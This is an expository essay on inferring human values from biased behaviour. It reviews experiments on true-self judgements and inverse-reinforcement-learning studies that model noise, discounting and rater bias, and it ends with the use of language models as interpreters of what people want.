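An observer can expose confirmation bias by intervening. If a restaurant serves one bad meal after another, an unbiased user will stop going, while a biased user who started out confident will keep going back. In simulations, the observer could tell the two apart about 95 per cent of the time after 16 bad meals when it could make the user return, and after 27 rounds when the user chose freely.

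Such interventions do not always work. If the user recognises every bad meal but overlooks some good ones, serving her more bad meals does not reveal her bias, because an unbiased user would react the same way. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening, and how to detect a fixed bias that makes some bad meals seem good.

They tested the method only on simulated users and do not recommend trying it on real ones in this form, because sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away and they think systems should never fabricate outcomes. They acknowledge that real choices may reflect habits or changing goals, which their model leaves out. The model also assumes that the user goes to restaurants for good meals, but someone who returns after sixteen bad dinners may be loyal to the cook rather than ignoring the evidence.

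## Experiments on how people attribute values to others

Armstrong attributes people's agreement about each other's values to a shared capacity for empathy. Psychologists have studied how people use this capacity by showing many people the same behaviour and asking what the agent wants. When the agent is a figure walking through a maze, people can assume it is fairly rational and infer its goal from its path, often correctly. Their answers also depend on their own moral views if the agent is torn over a moral choice.

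### Inferring a goal from a route

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people explain an action by asking which goals would make it sensible. They showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked which goal each figure was heading for. A model that treated the figures as fairly rational planners predicted people's answers well. This suggests that people make a similar assumption of rationality, but it does not show that their answers would be right about a real person's goals.

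An observer who reasons this way starts with an idea of how likely each reward function R is, then multiplies it by how likely R makes the observed path ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer relies on charity to estimate P(ζ | R), because judging how likely a path is requires assumptions about how well the walker plans and what she knows.

Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied walkers who plan well but overlook something. They imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food place but has not noticed that she can reach the bakery by cutting through an unlocked building. Suppose she goes out for coffee three times. On two trips the building is the only way to the bakery, and she goes to the fast-food place. On the third she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there.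 Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks the one she prefers 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure).

| Alice prefers | Knows about the building | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 |

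An observer who starts out undecided about her preference but assumes that she knows about the building will be 95 per cent sure that she prefers fast food. If the observer instead thinks there is an even chance that she knows about it, the observer will be 91 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

Rane and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 participants. Each participant watched replays of four simulated walkers, each crossing three mazes that had a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks in the way had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through if she noticed them. After watching each walker, participants said whether she knew about the notches and whether she preferred the pink goal.

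For three of the walkers, 98 or 99 per cent of participants got the preference right. The difficult walker preferred pink but did not know about the notches, so she reached the pink goal in only one maze. For her, 70 per cent of participants were right, and the other 30 per cent mistook her ignorance for a preference. An algorithm that assumed she knew about the notches inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while one that inferred her knowledge and preference together got the right answer. The second algorithm's answers also tracked people's more closely across the four walkers (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.76), but four cases are too few for that comparison to mean much. The 70 per cent is better evidence, since guessing would give 50.

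The instructions also helped the participants. Participants read that the notches were hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that every walker would always pick her preferred colour if she thought she could reach it (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, reproduced the instructions in an earlier version of the paper). So participants did not have to work out for themselves that a walker was rational or that she might have missed a notch. The experiment shows that most people can draw the right conclusion from charity about reasoning once somebody has told them that it applies and where it might mislead them.

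One great advantage of this experiment is that Rane and colleagues programmed the walkers, so they knew what each one preferred and could check whether participants were correct. Experiments on moral values almost never allow such a check.

### Jim's unwanted urges

Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder asked observers directly what another person values, in cases where the observers would have moral views of their own. Philosophers who separate values from desires, as we did with the addicted patient, have generally thought that a person values only what she endorses. Michael Smith takes endorsing something to mean believing it is good, while David Lewis takes it to mean wanting to want it.

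Knobe and Roedder (2009) wrote two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes he should advance everyone's interests equally, whatever their race, but he sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, Jim lives in a very racist culture and believes he should favour his own race, but he sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. In both stories he wishes the pull would go away, so on both Smith's and Lewis's views he does not value what it draws him towards. Participants agreed that the egalitarian Jim did not value discrimination, but they tended to say that the racist Jim valued equality.

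In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) repeated the experiment with 54 undergraduates. Each read one story and rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

| Statement about Jim | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
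| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |

The students had understood the stories. In both conditions they thought the pull came more from Jim's feelings than from his beliefs, and the small differences between conditions on those two questions could easily be due to chance. They disagreed about what he valued and about his "true self", which the questionnaire explained as the person he really is deep down.

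*Lovers of the Good* (Kauppinen 2006) describes another study, from an early draft by Knobe and Roedder, that gave the same story to two groups of people. In the story, Susan grew up religious, became an atheist at college and now thinks premarital sex is acceptable. She wants to sleep with her fiancé but feels guilty, and wishes the guilt would stop. Members of a Mormon Bible study group thought that refraining from premarital sex was good and said that Susan valued it. People in a Manhattan park thought that refraining was neutral and did not say that she valued it.

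This is close to the test for smuggled values, which varies the interpreter's ethics while keeping the evidence fixed. But the Mormons probably also knew more women who had left a strict religion and gone back to it, and that knowledge may explain some of the difference.

### A good self deep down

Newman and colleagues explain the answers about Jim by a general belief that everybody has a true self and that it is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) had found evidence for this belief in three studies. One study described a man whose feelings conflicted with his considered opinions. Some participants were told that he felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was perfectly acceptable. Others were told that he wanted to sleep with men but concluded that it was wrong. Liberals tended to attribute the belief that homosexuality is acceptable to his true self,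 but not the belief that it is wrong, while conservatives tended to do the reverse.

Participants' own views of homosexuality predicted their answers better than the idea that people identify a person with his considered beliefs, or with his feelings. In the first case, liberals and conservatives would both have attributed both beliefs to the man's true self, and in the second, neither group would have attributed either. But the two groups may also disagree about facts, such as whether a man's attraction to men could ever fade, and this would affect whether they expected his beliefs or his feelings to last.

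In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) published their plan in advance and repeated the other two studies with 803 Americans. Participants considered a person who had changed, rather than one who was torn, and rated how far the new behaviour reflected that person's true self. On a nine-point scale, the average rating was 6.81 for changes for the better, 5.23 for changes for the worse, and 5.74 for neutral changes, such as switching from one kind of computer to another.

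The belief in a good true self is only a tendency. When participants had to choose between the true self, a "surface self" learned from society, and neither, they chose the true self for about half of the bad changes (2.14 out of 4, against 2.72 for good ones). The pattern reversed in one example, where 59 per cent of those who read about a boss changing for the worse said the change came from the boss's true self, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about a boss changing for the better. Perhaps people suspect that bosses have reasons to seem nicer than they are.

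Lee and Feldman also compared political groups. Some of the changes suited conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious, and others suited liberal values, such as a sexist becoming egalitarian.

| Participants | Rating of liberal changes | Rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Lee and Feldman found a much stronger interaction between the participants' politics and the kind of change than the original study of 201 people did. One possible reason is that participants in the original study had to choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent. Conservatives still rated the liberal changes fairly high, unsurprisingly, since one of those changes was a greedy person becoming generous.

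Lee and Feldman left out the study of the man with conflicting attitudes, partly because religion is a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. Their results confirm that people's politics affect what they attribute to someone's true self, but the evidence about inner conflict still comes from the original experiment. They also cite De Freitas and colleagues, who examined misanthropy and cultural differences and reported a consistent tendency to see the true self as good. People in different cultures could share that tendency and still disagree about what is good, and so about what a particular person's true self is like.

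It is less clear that beliefs about the true self cause people's judgements about values. Among the undergraduates who read about Jim, ratings of his true self statistically accounted for part of the difference in what they said he valued, while ratings of his feelings and beliefs did not. But the students may have treated the questions about his true self and his values as nearly the same, since asking what draws Jim "deep down" is so close to asking what he "actually values".

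Newman and colleagues therefore tried to change the belief directly. They told 570 people that a man called John was either fundamentally good or fundamentally evil at his core, then gave them one of several stories about him. Across all the stories, the description affected people's answers. For example, people were more willing to say that John was happy living a bad life if they had been told he was evil, by about half a standard deviation. For the question about what John valued, the difference was only a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with groups of this size, so the causal evidence is weakest for values. Newman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have fully accepted the description and may have kept assuming there was some good in John.

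### Deciding which action was the mistake

Observers also have to decide whether an action shows what someone values or was a lapse. In two stories that Newman and colleagues borrowed from Paulo Sousa and Carlos Mauro, a professional assassin named John goes against his own decision. In one, he decides to quit because killing is wrong, but the next day he is swayed by the money and kills again. In the other, he decides to carry on, but the next day he is swayed by the feeling that killing is wrong and looks for a peaceful job.

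Newman and colleagues gave 139 adults one of these stories or a similar one about a robber. Participants rated John's weakness of will at 5.73 out of 9 when he lapsed into crime and 2.74 when he lapsed into decent behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they attributed the killing to John's planner and the change of heart to his reward function. They could not have inferred this division from his behaviour.

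Moral judgement may not fully explain the result. Money is a familiar temptation, and people may believe that a troubled conscience usually lasts longer than a desire for money. Someone with no moral view of murder could reach the same verdict from that belief. To rule this out, an experimenter would need two temptations that people expect to last equally long but judge differently on moral grounds.

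### Whether the concept of valuing is moral

Knobe and Roedder suggested that the ordinary concept of valuing has several criteria, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. These criteria include believing that something is good, being motivated to pursue it, feeling guilty about failing to, and wanting to want it. They added a moral criterion, whether the thing really is good. If they are right, two people could agree about everything in someone's mind and still disagree about what that person values.

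Kauppinen accepts that people more readily attribute a value to someone if they share it, but he denies that this makes the concept of valuing a moral one. On his account, "Jim values equality" describes only Jim's psychology, but the short story in an experiment leaves most of that psychology out, so readers have to guess the rest. They guess charitably, and so try to interpret Jim as, in Davidson's phrase, "a lover of the good".

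Kauppinen discusses an earlier version of the racial stories, in which the man is called George and also feels guilty. In one story, George was raised a racist and believes he should favour his own race, but feels guilty when he does. Kauppinen compares him to Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he should turn in an escaped slave but cannot bring himself to do it. We can easily imagine how George came to feel this guilt, perhaps by getting to know people he was raised to despise, so his racist belief looks like something he is growing out of. In the other story, George believes in equality but feels guilty when he helps people of other races in ways that disadvantage his own. Kauppinen finds this guilt almost unintelligible, so he treats it as a glitch with little connection to the rest of George's mind.

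Readers then judge that both Georges value equality, because they have imagined a different history for each. Kauppinen explains the answers about Susan in the same way. The park-goers see her guilt as left over from childhood, while the Mormons blame her new opinions on her friends and professors. He concedes that the Mormons' reading may take some wishful thinking, since Susan's desires, her beliefs and her wish to be rid of the guilt all count against it.

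Perhaps people avoid saying that someone "values" discrimination because it sounds like approval. Kauppinen mentions this possibility but doubts it, since we readily say that Hitler valued terrible things. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe treats the dispute as part of a larger one about whether our ordinary ways of understanding minds resemble a science or have morality built into them. Kauppinen's answer falls between the two, because on his account people use their morals to gather what they take to be facts.

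The results for Jim partly fit Kauppinen's account. The undergraduates did not rate the racist Jim's beliefs differently from the egalitarian Jim's, which counts against the simplest version of the account, on which readers just doubt that he is sincerely racist. But Kauppinen ends by saying that George values equality because his attitudes towards it are more deeply anchored in his true self, and that is roughly what the undergraduates said about Jim. The dispute is then about what the true self is. If it consists of whichever attitudes are most stable and best connected with the rest of a person's mind, then which attitudes belong to it is a psychological question. If people count an attitude as part of it because they approve of the attitude, Kauppinen's account still relies on Knobe and Roedder's moral criterion.

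Kauppinen proposed asking people who had read about George whether he probably feels bad when he sees someone of any race in serious pain, or probably has doubts about his moral beliefs. Kauppinen predicts that those who say yes will more often say that George values equality. But Knobe and Roedder could expect the same result, because anyone who has already decided that George values equality will expect him to feel bad about other people's pain.

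An experimenter could learn more by filling the gaps in advance, with longer stories in which both men have equally strong doubts, equally long histories and equally firm resistance to change, but in opposite directions. If people then treated the two alike, charity would explain the original difference. If they still said that only the racist valued what his urge drew him towards, that would favour the view that valuing is a moral concept. However, readers might not believe the stories, just as Kauppinen could hardly believe that someone would feel guilty about treating people equally.

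Asking for predictions would avoid some of this difficulty. Suppose a Mormon and a park-goer disagree about whether Susan values waiting until marriage. On Kauppinen's account, they should also disagree about whether she will regret not waiting, or go back to her church in ten years. If they make the same predictions but still disagree about what she values, their disagreement is probably about premarital sex rather than about Susan.

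The vignette studies cannot show whether liberals or conservatives are better judges of other people, because Jim and Susan are fictional and have no later behaviour to check the judgements against. Even if everyone had agreed about Jim, that would not have made them right. Researchers could ask the same questions about real people and then see what those people do, but this would not settle everything, because observers would have to interpret the later behaviour too. A real person in Susan's position might return to her church because she had always valued its teaching, or because she was lonely.

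## Tests of algorithms that learn preferences from imperfect choices

A researcher who programs an agent, as Rane and colleagues did with their walkers, knows exactly what it values. She can give the agent a reward function and a bias, run an algorithm on its behaviour, and see whether the algorithm recovers the reward function. Computer scientists have run many such tests. Algorithms that assume roughly the right bias often do well, but those that assume the wrong one can do worse than if they had ignored the behaviour.

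### Noisy rationality

Ng and Russell assumed that agents never make mistakes. Later researchers have usually assumed only that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability that someone picks an option proportional to exp(βR), where R is the option's reward and β is her degree of rationality. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. When a choice has later consequences, R is the total reward she can expect from it. The assumption is still charitable about people's reasoning, but it allows for mistakes, as long as they are random and the costly ones are rare.

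Suppose a woman eats cake rather than salad on 90 per cent of evenings. Dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other gives

P(cake) / P(salad) = exp(β × [R(cake) − R(salad)])

The left-hand side is 9. If β is 1, the reward for cake is higher than the other reward by ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 2, it is higher by about 1.1, because a weaker preference that she acts on more reliably would produce the same choices.

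Now suppose the modeller thinks that cake is tempting and adds a bias of 3 towards it, which affects what the woman picks but not what she wants. The gap plus 3 must then equal 2.2, so the gap is about −0.8, and the modeller concludes that the woman actually prefers salad.

| Assumed bias | Inferred gap in reward (β = 1) | Predicted evenings with cake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against cake (guilt) | 3.2 for cake | 90% |
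| None | 2.2 for cake | 90% |
| 2.2 towards cake | None | 90% |
| 3 towards cake (temptation) | 0.8 for salad | 90% |

Watching her for another thousand evenings would not help, because every row predicts the same behaviour, so the modeller has to choose the bias. The modeller might choose 3 because surveys have found that most people regret eating cake, or because she thinks people ought to eat salad, in which case she has put her own values into the answer.

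A good fit cannot confirm that a person is noisily rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model can fit any agent that has some chance of taking each available action. If the agent chose in some other way, the calculation still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's. To pick one reward function from the many that fit, the paper fixes the average reward in each situation, typically using knowledge of the field. For example, a medical researcher could measure rewards relative to standard care, using records of how earlier patients fared, though someone would have to decide which outcomes to record.

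Economists use the same formula but interpret it more charitably. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the agent always picks the best option, but that part of each option's reward varies from one occasion to the next and only the agent can observe it. If this hidden part follows a certain distribution, the choice probabilities exactly match those of the Boltzmann model. An economist would therefore conclude that the woman wanted salad on the evenings she chose it, though a computer scientist may consider those choices mistakes.

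The assumption can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice is a favourable case because few people are tempted to take a route they think they should avoid.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People's mistakes are often systematic, and an algorithm that treats them as random noise may mistake them for preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In their model, the agent values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient she is.

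Suppose the discount rate k is 1, and that, if eaten immediately, a donut is worth 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. The café is five steps from the agent's home, and the road there passes a donut shop after three. At home, the meal is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the donut 5/4, or about 1.3, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 5 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth about 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee this change of preference. A sophisticated agent would foresee it and take a longer road that avoids the shop.

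Their algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculates how well each explains the agent's route. In one test, the agent ended up at the donut shop on two trips and took the long road to the café on a third. The algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, whereas one that allowed only for noise inferred that she preferred donuts. The probability rose when the researchers changed their starting assumptions to make a high level of noise less likely.

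Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) said that she preferred the café. A majority that small could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that most people would infer this preference. But many of them clearly did more than count her visits. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of a trip that ended at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Other participants, who weren't given this background, favoured ordinary preferences or false beliefs in their written explanations. For example, she might not have known that a nearer donut shop was open. These explanations also did better in the algorithm's calculations.

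In these comparisons, the algorithm succeeded if it agreed with people, so people's judgement supplied the missing assumption. Evans and colleagues wanted later researchers to find another standard. Agreement with people is a reasonable standard for choices about lunch, although someone who disapproves of donuts may be quicker to see temptation even there. The experiments on Jim and Susan suggest that using this standard in more contentious cases would build people's moral views into the algorithm.

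Steinhardt and Evans later warned that designing an algorithm only to predict actions does little to make it infer values correctly. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could do better, but a small error in how it represents her plan could make it less accurate than the first. It might make up for this by predicting details, such as what she chooses to study. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this may help, but note that language models based on grammar had predicted the next word less well than cruder models that ignored grammar.

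They also simulated a woman with nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work, whichever day she does it, so a perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. She does it on the ninth. After six days, an algorithm that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 point to her. When she finished, it treated all her behaviour as noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

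Even the data can contain an interpretation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Before an algorithm can learn from this, somebody has to decide whether a reflex is an action that reveals the pilot's values. Researchers who use a ready-made program to label actions adopt its designers' answer, perhaps without noticing.

### Learning the bias from data

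An algorithm that allows for the wrong bias can do as badly as one that allows for none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An algorithm that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and a machine that acted on this inference might delete his draft so that he could write it again.

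Since nobody can list every human bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from data. They simulated agents moving around grids with rewards on seven squares. One agent planned perfectly, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve agents in all. After an algorithm had inferred the rewards, they calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards to plan. They also tested how well the algorithm predicted an agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

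| What the algorithm assumed about the planner | Share of possible reward collected (average of 12 agents) | Moves predicted correctly (perfect planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Rational at first, then adjusted to fit the data | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Nothing about its rationality | 2.6% | 72.4% |

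The last row is a practical example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about planners and rewards. The algorithm that assumed nothing about rationality predicted moves better than all the others but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. A researcher who chose the algorithm with the best predictions would have picked the worst one for the agent.

The two methods that learned the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption, but they relied on a neural network that imitated the agent's planning inaccurately. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least until such networks improved.

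One method still needed the researchers to supply the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, and the other needed them to assume that the agents were close to rational. Both also assumed that an agent has the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks.

*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids the inaccurate planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same kind of grids, it recovered nearly all the reward for every type of agent. The paper also tests the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on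 the true rewards. Methods that imitated these demonstrations made no progress.

In a simpler task, some demonstrations showed an arm consistently reaching for the wrong place, even the mirror image of the goal. A charitable interpreter would conclude that the arm wanted to be where it went. The network had been trained on many such arms together with their true goals, so it could infer the right place. With similar training, it could presumably learn that a mouse hates cheese but always fails to avoid it. When the true rewards are available for training, they can replace charitable assumptions about the agent.

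But the network needed a lot of them. In the main experiments it trained on 1,280 tasks, with 10,000 situations scored in each. With only 80 tasks and 100 scores in each, its performance on one version of the pick-up task fell from 78 to 2 per cent. The scores came from the simulator, so the people who wrote its reward functions decided what counted as success. A hospital has no such scores for its patients. If it trained a network on past refusals of treatment, somebody would have to label what each patient had valued, and the network would learn to reproduce that person's interpretations.

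### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased agent can reveal more about its rewards than a rational one, if the algorithm correctly models the bias.

If the woman were perfectly rational and preferred cake, she would eat it every evening, and we would learn nothing about how strongly she preferred it. But if she is noisily rational and we know β, eating it on 90 per cent of evenings indicates a stronger preference than eating it on 60 per cent.

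Chan and colleagues got a similar result from simulated drivers merging into traffic. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, an algorithm watching them learned almost nothing about their reward functions, because they all merged in much the same way. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, the algorithm's uncertainty fell by about half, because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged. In a set of small random environments, seven of the eight biases tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

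When the algorithm wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. One short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it could not see another one further off. The algorithm assumed the agent had considered both, so it inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

In many cases, an algorithm that modelled the right kind of bias but the wrong strength inferred an agent's preferences better than one that modelled the agent as noisily rational. An algorithm that modelled one kind of short-sightedness as another also did better.

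In all these simulations, the researchers knew the bias because they had programmed it. Chan and colleagues say they did not test real people because, to check an algorithm's answers, they would have had to know what their subjects really wanted. To find that out, they would have had to assume which biases affected the subjects' behaviour and reports. If those assumptions were wrong, the check would be wrong too.

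They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when showing a robot what they want. The missing assumption would then come from an agreement between the person and the robot's designers about how to read her behaviour. This might work for teaching a robot to drive, but it would not help interpret somebody who has made no such agreement.

### How much a small error matters

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a model's errors can distort the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

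The discouraging result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering a car. For any model and any data, there could be a driver who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. Hong and colleagues construct this driver by changing only the probabilities of the exact actions in the data. He slightly favours the exact steering angles that were recorded, but hardly favours angles a fraction of a degree away. The researchers think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

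The encouraging result excludes such people by requiring choices to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to switch to vanilla. If this holds, then

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The model's error is the distance between the probabilities it predicts and the true ones, and c is larger when choices distinguish more clearly between reward functions. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the rewards. Hong and colleagues also tested the effect of model error in simulated grids and a video game about landing a spacecraft, partly with data from human players, and found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

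This supports efforts to improve models of human behaviour, but we can't use it to check whether a particular model is good enough. The theorem measures a model's error by what the model would predict given the agent's true rewards. Suppose the woman really prefers salad by 0.8 and has a temptation bias of 3. Given her true rewards, a model that omits this bias would predict cake on 31 per cent of evenings, which is badly wrong. But the modeller doesn't know the true rewards. She fits rewards to the data, finds a gap of 2.2 in favour of cake, and gets perfect predictions. The modeller could discover the model's large error only if she already knew what the woman wants.

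Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong model of how people choose still gives the right answer. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, they proved that such a model almost never recovers the right reward function. But assuming noisy rationality still identifies the best actions if the person takes them more often than any others. That condition is a fairly weak form of charity and probably holds for most people's everyday choices, though not for those of the woman who prefers salad or the addicted patient.

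### Agents who are still learning

One of Armstrong's readers suggested assuming that agents learn from experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out how much an observer could infer under this assumption. In one of their examples, a film service's user is still finding out what she likes and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An algorithm that treated her early choices as informed would misjudge her tastes.

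They first assumed only that her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero as she learns. They proved that an observer can then identify her favourite option, but in general can learn nothing about how much she likes the others. If she watches only thrillers, she may love thrillers and hate comedies, or she may like both equally, so the observer would not know what to offer her if the thrillers ran out.

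Their second assumption is that she is noisily rational about her own estimates of her tastes, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then count how often she chooses each genre and apply the Boltzmann formula, as if she had known her tastes from the start. Her early mistakes matter less as she watches more films. If her estimates improve at a typical rate, observing her for four times as long roughly halves the proven upper limit on the observer's average error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these results mathematically but did not test them on people.

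The modeller still has to supply β and assume that the viewer's beliefs about her own tastes are becoming more accurate. The model also keeps her reward function fixed throughout. If she comes to love thrillers after watching twenty of them, the model treats this as her discovering a taste she always had. But watching them may have given her the taste, much as button X could have changed what gave Armstrong's agent pleasure. An observer who disapproved of thrillers might well prefer that explanation.

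### Giving less weight to biased ratings

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings. A rater sees two answers and picks the one they think is better, and a reward model learns scores that explain these choices. The standard method uses the Boltzmann formula with the same β for every rating, so it treats all raters as equally rational about everything.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each rating its own β. A language model estimates the probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula lowers β as that probability rises. One of their examples is a famous puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is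 a bank teller.

Letting β differ between raters can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If β is 1 for all of them, the biased answer scores 1.1 higher. If β is 0.1 for the three and 0.9 for the one, the correct answer scores about 1.7 higher. The correct answer scores higher whenever the single rater's β is more than three times that of the others.

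Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biased answers. They simulated the ratings rather than collecting them from people, with three biased choices for every correct one. On the larger set, the chatbot gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time before this training, less than 2 per cent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted β. When half the simulated ratings were biased and half were correct, the figures after training were 47.9 per cent with a fixed β and 82.7 per cent with the adjusted β.

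The method worked only where the language model could recognise the bias. Results improved by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, and by at most 1 point for the four it detected with less than 55 per cent accuracy. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the language model's scores were backwards, and reversed them where they were. The missing assumption therefore came partly from the language model and partly from the people who wrote the questions and decided which answers were correct.

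This is hard to object to for the Linda puzzle, because the laws of probability determine the answer regardless of what anyone values. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But some biases on such lists are closer to matters of taste. One of the eight biases in the smaller set is the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. A man who finishes a dull novel because he has already read 400 pages may be committing the fallacy, or he may value finishing what he starts.

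The method checks for bias in the rater's chosen answer as well as in the question. Horter and colleagues have a good reason for this, since someone who gets a tricky question right deserves more trust than someone who gets it wrong. But when there is no agreed right answer, the same rule would give full weight to raters who agree with the language model and discount those who do not.

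## Language models as interpreters of human values

Horter and colleagues used a language model to decide which ratings were biased. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong had already argued that we could use such models more broadly, by describing someone's behaviour to one and asking what the person wants. Behaviour alone cannot show what people want, but the model's answer would also draw on the assumptions people normally use to understand one another. A model has to pick up many of these assumptions to predict the text of novels, newspapers and advice columns, which are full of people explaining each other's behaviour.

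This would spare programmers from listing those assumptions. But a model that learns to interpret people from other people's writing may also learn the writers' mistakes, and it may learn some people's morals better than others'.

### Armstrong's questions to GPT-3

Armstrong tried the idea on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He told it that Kasparov, playing Deep Blue for $700,000, had made a slightly worse queen move than he could have, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did. Armstrong then changed the opponent to a young daughter he was trying to encourage, and the model answered that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game. In another question, someone grew red in the face and shouted insults at people. The model answered that this person did not seem to want to help them. When Armstrong asked for an exception, it answered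 that the person might be trying to alert them to a mistake.

These were easy questions, and the one about the daughter nearly contained its own answer. Armstrong chose the examples and judged the answers himself, so the test shows at most that the model's assumptions resembled his. He also warned that a machine could write fluently about "human flourishing" without meaning what we mean by it, and that we have no definition of the term that covers every future situation.

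One reader doubted that either problem would be serious, since text reflects the world it describes. Another pointed out that people seldom write down what they infer about someone's wants from that person's actions, and are often wrong when they do. This reader suggested asking the model how a person with a given goal would behave, then working backwards from what the person did to infer their goal.

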